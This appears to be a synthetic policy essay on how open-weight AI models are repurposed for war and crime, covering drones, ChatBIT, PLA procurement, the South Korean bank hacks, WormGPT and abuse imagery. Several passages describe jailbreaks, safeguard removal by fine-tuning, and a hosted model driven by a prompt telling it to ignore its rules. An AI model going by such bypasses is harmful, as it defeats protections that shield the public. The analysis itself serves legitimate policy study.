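# Governing the Repurposing of Released AI Models for Military or Harmful Roles

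## What it means to repurpose a released model

A trained artificial intelligence model is a large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different aspects of its input, and so how it behaves. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science for policymakers. Copying the weights, however, costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it.

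Some developers publish their models' weights instead of keeping them on their own servers. Anyone can download these open-weight models, whatever the licence says about use. Repurposing such a model means using it in a way its developer did not intend or has forbidden. For example, an army might install a general language model to draft its staff papers, or a criminal might retrain an image generator. Developers and governments would like to know whether anyone can prevent repurposing, or even detect it, once the weights are public.

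### Open weights and hosted access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of model openness. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, people can use it through an app. At the third, customers' own software can query it through a programming interface (an API), and at the fourth, customers can also retrain it through that interface. At the fifth, the developer releases the weights for download. The sixth level adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions. Most models that the press labels "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers hold back the training data and code. This matters little for repurposing, since nobody needs the original training data to run or retrain a finished model. The important difference for repurposing is between the fourth level and the fifth,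 where the weights become available for download.

When a model is closed, every request passes through the company's machines. The company can check who its customers are, log what they ask, filter the answers and close accounts. OpenAI did this with several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It told the US government that it could not have done so if the weights had been public, because the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report by the telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, points out that these hackers had chosen closed models. Hosted access did not keep them away, though it did let OpenAI see them and cut them off.

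Releasing a model's weights also limits how its developer can fix problems found later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month. It could stop offering the file, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

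Customers have also used retraining interfaces to override the safeguards of hosted models, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidance that the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. But a host can switch off the retrained version. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but cannot recall them after release.

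### Three routes to a new role

The simplest way to repurpose a released model is to use it unchanged. A model that summarises contracts for a law firm will also summarise captured documents for an intelligence staff. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and some release separate filters with the weights. But a user who runs the model on their own computer can delete the filters, and can use published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. For this reason, Tse and colleagues count ordinary users who cannot modify weights among the people who can misuse an open model.

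The second route is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller data set to change what it does. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. Most people who adapt large models therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021).

A model contains many weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn a layer's inputs into its outputs. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and adds to it the product of two much thinner ones, B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes

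h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user chooses r, the rank, which is small. Training changes only B and A, which together have r × (d + k) entries, compared with d × k in the frozen matrix W₀. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first and moves away from it during training.

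Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and adapted only two kinds of matrix in each layer. The saved adapter took up 35 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of the model's 350 gigabytes. In their tests the adapted models performed about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the method also suits vision models.

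The 0.8 percent is easy to over-read. It counts the numbers that training changes, and the frozen weights still have to sit in memory while that happens. For GPT-3 the memory requirement fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is a big saving but nowhere near a hundredfold one. The person doing the work also needs examples of the new task and some skill. (What fine-tuning costs in computing power is a subject of its own.)

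The small size of an adaptation file makes adaptation harder to control. A person can share the 35-megabyte file without sharing the model, since the recipient can download the model from its usual public source. Alternatively, the person can add the weight changes, BA, to the original weights, W₀, and save the sum. The result has the same dimensions as the original and runs at the same speed, so an inspector would have to compare the weights or test the model's behaviour to tell that it had been altered.

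Engineers call a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging or compression a derivative model. Derivatives spread like any other file, and this weakens any argument that rests on how hard fine-tuning is. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users through skilled developers and professional teams to actors with resources like a developer's own, and then warn against looking at any tier alone. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which the ordinary user needs only to download it. (Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is a separate matter. It needs no weights, so hosted models are exposed to it as well.)

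The third route is to build other software around the model without changing its weights. A language model has no data on an army's fuel stocks, but a program can look up the records and add them to the prompt. Tse and colleagues identify this as a limit on removing hazardous material from training data, because the model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt. An object detector draws a box around a vehicle in a video frame, and code that the detector's developer never sees determines whether that box is used to count traffic or steer a drone. In practice, people combine the routes, for example by fine-tuning a detector on new images and then connecting it to a machine.

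### From publication to use

Repurposing a released model involves six steps. Some of them can merge into one if the user skips adaptation or downloads the model directly onto the final machine.

| Step | Who could intervene | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Publication: the developer releases the weights | The developer, and any government with authority over it | Test results on the model's abilities; no users yet |
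| Hosting: a website stores and lists the files | The hosting site, and courts or regulators with power over it | The files, their description, the uploader's account, download counts |
| Download: a user copies the files | The hosting site or a network operator | At most an account and an internet address; not the purpose |
| Adaptation: someone fine-tunes the model or builds software around it | The person doing it; a cloud company, if they rent computers | The cloud company sees a customer and a workload; on private machines, no outsider sees anything |
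| Installation: someone puts the model on the machine that will run it | Sellers of chips and boards; the organisation that commissions the system | Orders and deliveries of hardware, seldom the model that will run on it |
| Use: the system does its job | The user's own superiors; police and courts; in war, the other side | Effects in the world, and logs for those with access |

At the first step, a developer has the most control over a model but the least information, because it can test what the model is able to do but can only guess who will want it and for what. Z.AI tried to narrow this gap with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, the company then offered wider access through its servers, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Governments can also examine models before release, which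 matters especially for open models because nobody can reverse their release. In August 2026 the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary testing of advanced models before release, but Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would fall outside it. Xinhua added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the exemption covers American open-weight models and might lapse for ones that later make a leap in capability.

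Hosting is surprisingly concentrated. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited the licences of 1.6 million models on a single site, Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that when a site like that removes a model, many casual wrongdoers will fail to find it, while motivated ones will get a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Once users download a model's weights, they can run them locally, where the original developer cannot see how they are used. NTIA notes that American developers therefore cannot tell when or how rival states are using their models for military research. The people adapting a model and the organisation they work for are best placed to know its purpose, but they may also be the least likely to want it stopped.

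People who write about this problem often look for a chokepoint, meaning a step that most users must pass through and that some identifiable party can close. Publication is a chokepoint, but the developer can use it only once. Hosting is a chokepoint for casual users. Adapting a model on a private computer is not, because no outsider can close that step. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if they act at the right chokepoints.

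*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware is the best candidate for control because governments can inspect or withhold it. Weights are files that anyone can distribute instantly, so the paper considers them more like encryption than centrifuges. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, left open whether the better analogy is nuclear exports or the Cold War bans on public-key cryptography, which have since been repealed. The encryption analogy seems right for the weights themselves. Whether hardware controls can make up for the difficulty of controlling weights depends on how much hardware the model needs.

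### Models that need servers and models that fit on a board

Open-weight models vary widely in size. Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most-downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill a terabyte of memory, so running such a model takes a rack of specialised chips and enough power and cooling to support them. Smaller language models run on a good laptop but are usually less capable.

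Vision models can be far smaller. The lightest versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, have about three million parameters, or three megabytes at the same precision. A cheap hobbyist single-board computer can run one on battery power with no network connection. These models only find and label objects in a picture, but that may be enough to guide a camera or a vehicle.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise. This barrier may limit petty criminals, but it does little to stop armies, which can buy servers. Small vision models don't have this barrier. The boards they run on have many innocent uses, so an order tells a seller almost nothing about what the customer plans to do.

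### Why "military" and "harmful" are different categories

Much military use is lawful, and some of it is what the developer's own government wants, so it can't be treated simply as a kind of misuse. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for a supportive environment for open models and credits them with "geostrategic value". In May 2026 the U.S. defence department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, which the technology news site TechSpot describes as useful to the Pentagon because engineers can inspect and modify them. The War Department counted 1.3 million users of its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the platform's first five months.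 Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) puts the total at almost 1.7 million by July.

Much of this work is routine, and CSIS mentions paperwork and document search among the likely applications. The reasons it gives for a military to want open models would also apply to any large organisation with secrets. Such an organisation can run the models on its own machines, retune them with its own data and change contractors without losing them.

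Open weights also free a military from the developer's conditions. The Pentagon left Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, out of its agreements after a dispute over the company's safety restrictions on military use, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that the Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the government can download gpt-oss and run it on isolated classified systems, with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, so it evidently wants more from a supplier than freedom from conditions.

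People judge the same military capability differently depending on who uses it. NTIA lists target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms among the uses that "countries of concern" might pursue with American open models, and treats this as a national security risk. American forces are interested in similar tools. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite the models' alleged use for Chinese military purposes as a sign of how difficult such terms are to enforce. Many serious harms are not military, such as fraud and the production of child abuse images, which are crimes whoever commits them. An army can also use a lawful tool for an unlawful purpose.

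A rule against military use would cover an allied army's filing system but not a fraudster's use of the same model. A rule against harmful use works only if someone knows who is running the model and what they are doing with it, and the weights contain no record of either.

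## How released models have been adapted for war and crime

Researchers have had to learn about repurposing from what users leave behind. They have read purchase notices and academic papers, taken apart crashed drones and, in one case, found a server that a hacker had left open to the internet. A paper about a military chatbot shows that somebody built one, though soldiers may not have used it. A crashed drone shows that an army used a system in combat, but researchers often can't tell which model the engineers started from.

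### Ukraine: public vision models on cheap drones

Ukrainian companies fit drones with small image-recognition models that help them find a target and fly to it. Kateryna Bondar described the practice in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that engineers increasingly start from open-source vision software and existing models, which saves time and money on drones that will be destroyed in use. She doesn't name a particular base model in her key findings.

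A public detector has learned from a large collection of everyday photographs to pick out edges, textures and shapes. To fine-tune it, an engineer keeps most of its weights, replaces the list of labels and trains the model further on pictures of, for example, armoured vehicles. This takes far fewer pictures than training a detector from scratch. According to Bondar, companies collect the pictures during their own battlefield operations or from social media. The defence ministry also selects relevant parts of its much larger archive and lets companies train on them inside a protected military system.

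The companies keep their models and data sets small so that the models run on cheap chips and the companies can retrain them quickly when the Russians change their camouflage or put out new decoys. They sell the software loaded on a compact chip, sometimes with a camera, as a module that fits a small quadcopter, a long-range drone or a gun turret on a ground vehicle.

In the most often quoted figures from this work, Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Jamming can cut the video link a pilot uses to steer a drone to impact, but the software can fly the last stretch alone. If attempts are independent and each drone succeeds with probability p, a crew needs 1/p drones per success on average, or 5 to 10 drones at the old rates and fewer than 1.5 at the new ones. Bondar separately reports a fall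 from eight or nine drones per target to one or two, so her figures are at least consistent with each other.

The reported results still need some care, because Bondar's interviewees include people who make these systems and have an interest in how well they appear to work. Success is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a chosen point of the target. Most importantly for open weights, the improvement comes from autonomous navigation as a whole, which also requires a camera, tracking software and a flight controller. A company that had trained its own detector from scratch might have got the same result. Nobody has published a comparison that isolates what the public models contributed.

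Other effects are easier to trace to the recognition software. Bondar found that it had extended the range at which drones could recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. Soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. But the scale was small when she wrote. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, and it built nearly two million drones of all kinds that year. People still decided what to attack, and Bondar concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield.

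Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on these modules because Russian engineers can copy captured hardware within weeks. The encryption also slows anyone trying to copy the model, and it keeps outsiders who find a module from learning much about where its model came from.

### Russia: foreign language models and a drone that chose its own target

Russia has used a wider range of released models than Ukraine has. In her April 2026 follow-up study for CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar found that Russian developers generally adapt existing models rather than build large ones from scratch. They turn Western open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, into applications for government offices and the armed forces. Russia's AI strategy acknowledges that the country has limited access to advanced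 computers and foreign research.

Bondar drew on official documents, public statements, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed groups of engineers. These sources are good evidence that Russian developers use these models, but much weaker evidence of how well the resulting applications work or what they newly enable a Russian staff officer to do. In April 2025, President Putin asked for domestically produced, "protected" AI in automated command systems. A foreign model is not domestically produced, but a copy on a Russian server is protected in one sense, because its developer cannot switch it off.

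Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted Russian V2U drones found a computer able to run recognition software but no parts for an operator's control link. Observers had also seen these drones fly through heavy jamming, pick targets independently and use painted markings to coordinate with each other. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. A year earlier, Bondar had not found one on either side.

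A second type, the Molniya, began as a garage project by civilian engineers and volunteers. The Russian state paid for mass production after the design had proved effective in battle. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. The details come from The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators sent the drone towards a particular gas station and that its software chose the target on the final stretch. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded there.

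Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. (Her April study already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, a word that also covers the injured.)

Investigators could tell what the software was for because the Russians, unlike the Ukrainian companies, had not encrypted it. On a recovered Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that reaches Russia through resellers, they found images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system was trained to recognise and attack. The Insider does not make clear whether this computer came from the drone in Zaporizhzhia or from the wreckage of another one.

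Neither the list of objects nor the terrain images show where the model came from. The Russian engineers may have retrained a public detector, as Ukrainian engineers do, or trained their own. No published account identifies the base model, so the strike cannot be counted as a case of repurposing an open model. It is still evidence of what a small vision model can do on a board that costs a few hundred dollars. To determine the model's origin, an examiner would have to compare the recovered weights with those of public models.

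### China: one chatbot and many purchase notices

The best-known military derivative of an open language model is ChatBIT. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions described in a June 2024 paper how they built it from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions. Two of the researchers' institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Reuters drew wider attention to the paper in November 2024.

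The researchers wrote that ChatBIT did better than some models with roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's ability, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put the system into service. Meta replied that it had not authorised the use. Its head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, doubted that so little data could have achieved much. Her doubt was reasonable as far as adding knowledge is concerned. Even at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, the 100,000 records would come to 100 million tokens, one twenty-thousandth of the two trillion on which Meta had trained Llama 2. Changing a model's behaviour takes less data. Fine-tuning on a small data set can teach a model to answer in the format a staff officer wants and to stop refusing military questions, which may have been most of what the researchers wanted.

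ChatBIT was probably not the only such tool. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on a mixture of open and proprietary models. Its list of foreign suppliers includes Meta and BigScience, which release weights, and OpenAI, whose main models are closed. The company also thought the PLA was prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence work, having probably noticed the limits of general ones.

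Most of the remaining evidence consists of purchase notices, which the PLA publishes in great numbers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of them from 2023 and 2024 to identify the PLA's priorities in command, intelligence and targeting. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, its name began to appear in the notices. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The foundation acknowledges that these are a minute share of the total, since the procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters received the findings early and reported, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that it could not verify all of the tenders.

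The newest collection of evidence is a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the report's purchasing records. They begin in October 2024, when the PLA sought GLM models from the company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) for an office network where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it requested four families of Chinese models for writing software and building agents, and required all of them to run on an internal network with no internet access. In July it requested a local model for a relatively harmless use, helping to write medical records and assisting with clinical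 decisions.

The most aggressive item is a notice of 10 July for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attack and defence. The PLA wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" there. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province that uses the same two phrases. Purchasing officers may be reusing a template, or different units may want the same product, so each notice does not necessarily represent a new capability. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

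Open models suit an army well because it needs models that work offline. But a Chinese company could also give the PLA its closed weights under a private contract. According to the committees, people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the unit and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed. If there is such a channel, public release is only one way for the army to get a Chinese model.

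In February 2025 the Chinese state arms company Norinco showed a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself on combat-support tasks at 50 kilometres an hour, Reuters reported later that year. The Jamestown Foundation found that some trials of DeepSeek systems had begun. Neither account shows a military unit relying on a DeepSeek system in the field.

### Copying a model through its answers

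Military researchers can also use distillation, which works even on models whose developers never released the weights. In the original version of the method, the model in training (the student) sees more than the answers of the model it copies (the teacher). For a prompt x, the teacher gives every possible next token y a probability p(y|x), and the student gives it a probability q(y|x). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

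L = −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. L is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the text, not the full set of probabilities. The text is enough for a simpler version, in which the customer sends many prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford did this for less than $600, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did, but had less knowledge.

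In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 papers and patents on distillation by Chinese military researchers. These are evidence of interest and some laboratory work, but many patents never lead to a product. Chinese companies have gone further. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee write that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models.

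Only a host that notices unusual customers can catch this kind of copying. The copier also needs a student model that can already write. Stanford's team started from one because 52,000 examples would not have taught an untrained model to write. A laboratory that cannot train its own base model therefore needs released weights for the student, even when the teacher is closed.

### The South Korean breaches

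In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into South Korean financial companies. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms included four banks, several savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses. The breach at Shinhan Bank alone exposed the details of about 25,000 customers, including their incomes and loan limits (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

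This is the best-documented criminal case because the attacker was careless. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the attacks to a single internet address, where anyone could open the attacker's folders. According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the folders included a working copy of a program called ARTEX and instructions in Chinese on how a language model should carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A related server in Hong Kong held the attacker's session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

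The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source agent for penetration testing that connects to outside language models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The attacker used it mainly with DeepSeek v4.1-flash to find weaknesses and break into particular services. The attacker got into one bank through a service where brokers check the progress of loans, and into another through a system for employees' mobile work. The attacker ran other Claude Code sessions on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and on Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI.

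CrowdStrike's findings, as reported, mention no fine-tuning. The attacker built on the models with software and prompts, which is the cheapest way to repurpose a model and the hardest to detect from its weights. The attacker may not have downloaded any weights either. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes a passage from the news site BleepingComputer saying that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker "likely" reached DeepSeek through a reseller of hosted access. The case therefore probably involved mostly the misuse of hosted models, though it looks at first like the misuse of an open one.

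Open weights may have helped indirectly. Any company can host an open model, so a customer the developer turns away can look for a less careful host. It is unclear whether this reseller ran its own copy of DeepSeek or passed the requests on to the developer. If it passed them on, the developer could have cut off the attack at its own servers.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner present South Korea as an "early warning" about Chinese open-weight models, but their report has better evidence for that worry elsewhere. The committees write that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Its ability was about level with that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also say that anyone can remove the open model's safeguards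 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The South Korean attacker, however, seems to have needed neither that level of ability nor to have paid to remove safeguards.

The attacker's identity is also uncertain. In one session, the user asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old who had studied at the South China University of Technology, but had first entered a birth date in 2007, which does not match that age. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Bot Mutiny adds that the records show no definite plan to profit from the bank data, although the attacker asked Claude to suggest Telegram groups where the data might sell. In mid-October, regulators were still investigating whether one group had carried out all of the attacks.

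President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Weak security at the banks had made the attacks easier. Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found deficiencies at 130, including missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring, which an experienced human hacker could also have exploited. AI seems to have helped most with speed, by letting an attacker who may have been working alone target many companies within a couple of weeks.

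The developer of ARTEX, who uses the name Autumn-27, closed its source on 8 October and stopped updating it. Like withdrawing a model from a website, this did little to limit access. Bot Mutiny reports that English and Korean versions of the old code remain available.

Other intruders may also be pairing an open Chinese model with an American agent program, much as in the South Korean case. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state operators against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The operators reportedly used DeepSeek-v4-pro to reason about the attack and Claude Code to carry out commands. Deepwatch's summary warrants further investigation but does not yet amount to a documented case.

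### Criminal chatbots and images of child abuse

Some criminals sell chatbots to other criminals. The first to become well known was WormGPT, which the email security company SlashNext found on a hacking forum in July 2023. Its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it on data about malware. SlashNext asked it for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fake invoice, and considered the result alarmingly persuasive. The test supports the claim that WormGPT would write such emails, but the only evidence for its base model and training is what the seller said while advertising it.

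Later products under the same name were built on other models. In 2025 researchers at Cato Networks, another security company, got two of them to reveal their hidden instructions. One used Grok, a closed model, through its ordinary interface, with a prompt telling it to ignore its rules. The other ran on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. A buyer would have had trouble telling the difference. A jailbroken hosted model can evidently stand in for an open one for writing fraudulent emails, at least until the host notices and closes the account.

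The strongest evidence that released weights did harm comes from image generators. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, studied one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. IWF analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal, and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

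The offenders mostly used Stable Diffusion, an image model whose developers released its weights in 2022, and its derivatives. They could run it on their own computers with no filter and no log. They also fine-tuned it to produce abuse imagery and to reproduce the faces of particular children, including known victims of past abuse. They shared the small fine-tuned files, so one person with some technical skill could supply a whole forum. When the IWF returned to the same forum in 2024, it found more than 3,500 further criminal images.

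This evidence is better than the evidence for most military cases, because the analysts examined the output itself against a legal standard and the offenders discussed their tools openly among themselves. The harm also does not depend on whether the model outperforms other software, because making or possessing the image is a crime.

### How much open weights added

It helps to sort these cases by how far each one got toward use. A paper or patent shows somebody had an idea and perhaps tested it. A purchase notice shows an organisation wants something and may have the money for it. A prototype shows the system works, at least under its builders' own conditions. Only a fielded system has been used on somebody, and its base model is often the hardest to identify.

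| Case | Base model | What users changed | Furthest stage on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone modules | Public vision models, names unpublished | Retrained on battlefield images | Fielded |
| Russian state and military applications | Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek | Adapted into custom software | Built; effect in combat unknown |
| Strike in Zaporizhzhia | Unknown | Unknown | Fielded |
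| ChatBIT | Llama 2 13B | Fine-tuned on 100,000 dialogue records | Prototype in a paper |
| PLA cyber range and command system | DeepSeek, Qwen | Nothing yet | Purchase notice |
| South Korean breaches | DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | Added attack software and prompts | Used in real attacks |
| WormGPT and its successors | GPT-J (by the seller's account), Mixtral, Grok | Fine-tuning or a jailbreak prompt | On sale |
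| Child abuse imagery | Stable Diffusion | Fine-tuned on abuse imagery and on real children | In regular use |

How much the release of weights contributed depends on what the user could have done without them. For small vision models, it probably did not contribute very much. A detector with three million parameters takes little compute to train from scratch, and an army with thousands of labelled pictures of enemy vehicles already has the data, which is the difficult part to get. Public models gave Ukrainian engineers tested code and a head start of perhaps some months, which is valuable in a war, but the engineers would very likely have built guided drones anyway.

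China could also have managed without Llama. By the time the ChatBIT paper appeared, Alibaba had already published a Qwen model of about the same size, which the researchers could have used instead with little trouble. In later notices, the PLA requests Chinese models by name. Chinese developers might have progressed more slowly in general if Meta had never released Llama. That is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that the PLA depends on American weights.

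Russia gained more, because it is short of computing capacity. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. Llama 2 13B, trained on two trillion tokens, therefore took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Russia's AI strategy started from a national computing capacity of 0.073 exaflop, or 7.3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running at full rated speed on nothing else, those machines would have needed about 25 days. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 release, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and would have taken the same machines more than 16 years. These figures are rough, since the official capacity may be measured in slower, high-precision arithmetic and real training runs never reach the rated speed. Russian companies such as Sber and Yandex do train language models, but with this capacity Russia could not have produced the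 largest open models itself, and it was able to download them for free.

The people who made child abuse images gained the most from released models. Stable Diffusion's developer says the first version took about $600,000 in computing to train, and training also required skilled staff and billions of captioned images. No dark web forum would have organised that, and a company hosting an image generator can filter requests and report users to the police. The South Korean attacker, by contrast, had access to closed models and used one.

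## How commercial drones became weapons and what makers and states did about it

Commercial drones are the closest recent precedent for repurposed AI models. Armed groups and armies turned these cheap civilian products into weapons, although the largest manufacturer, DJI of Shenzhen, China, said it opposed this. DJI tried several ways of discouraging military use, and governments added export controls and purchasing rules. Hardly any of these measures stopped the conversion of drones into weapons, but several either slowed it, made it more expensive, or revealed who was doing it.

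### From camera drone to bomber

DJI unveiled its first Phantom, a small ready-to-fly quadcopter, in January 2013. An Islamic State video from August 2014 showed the group flying one, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016). The group filmed and scouted with its drones, and later used them to guide suicide drivers through Mosul and correct its mortar fire, none of which required modifying the drones.

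Dropping bombs required only a small change to the drone. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes a plastic tube fixed to the drone and a release mechanism driven by a small servo motor, a cheap part common in model aircraft. The munition was usually a 40-millimetre grenade with a tail of plastic, metal or wood, whichever the workshop had. An earlier study from the same West Point research centre called the mechanism something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together".

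At its peak in spring 2017, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. The head of US Special Operations Command recalled a day when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance on Mosul nearly stopped. Military officials believe the bombs killed more than a dozen people in all, few for a campaign of that size. But they wounded many more. A surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone received at least ten people wounded by drone bombs a day.

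Keeping up that pace took more organisation than the engineering did. The Islamic State bought drones and components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, often openly. On 24 March 2015 one buyer placed the same $1,376 order for drone parts twelve times with a single company, sometimes under different names, all for delivery to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town an hour's drive from territory the group held. These early parts were probably for a project to counter American drones, and the network later bought complete quadcopters. Routine checks caught a few purchases. One seller cancelled an order because the delivery address did not match the buyer's PayPal account, and Turkish authorities held a shipment of rocket flight computers.

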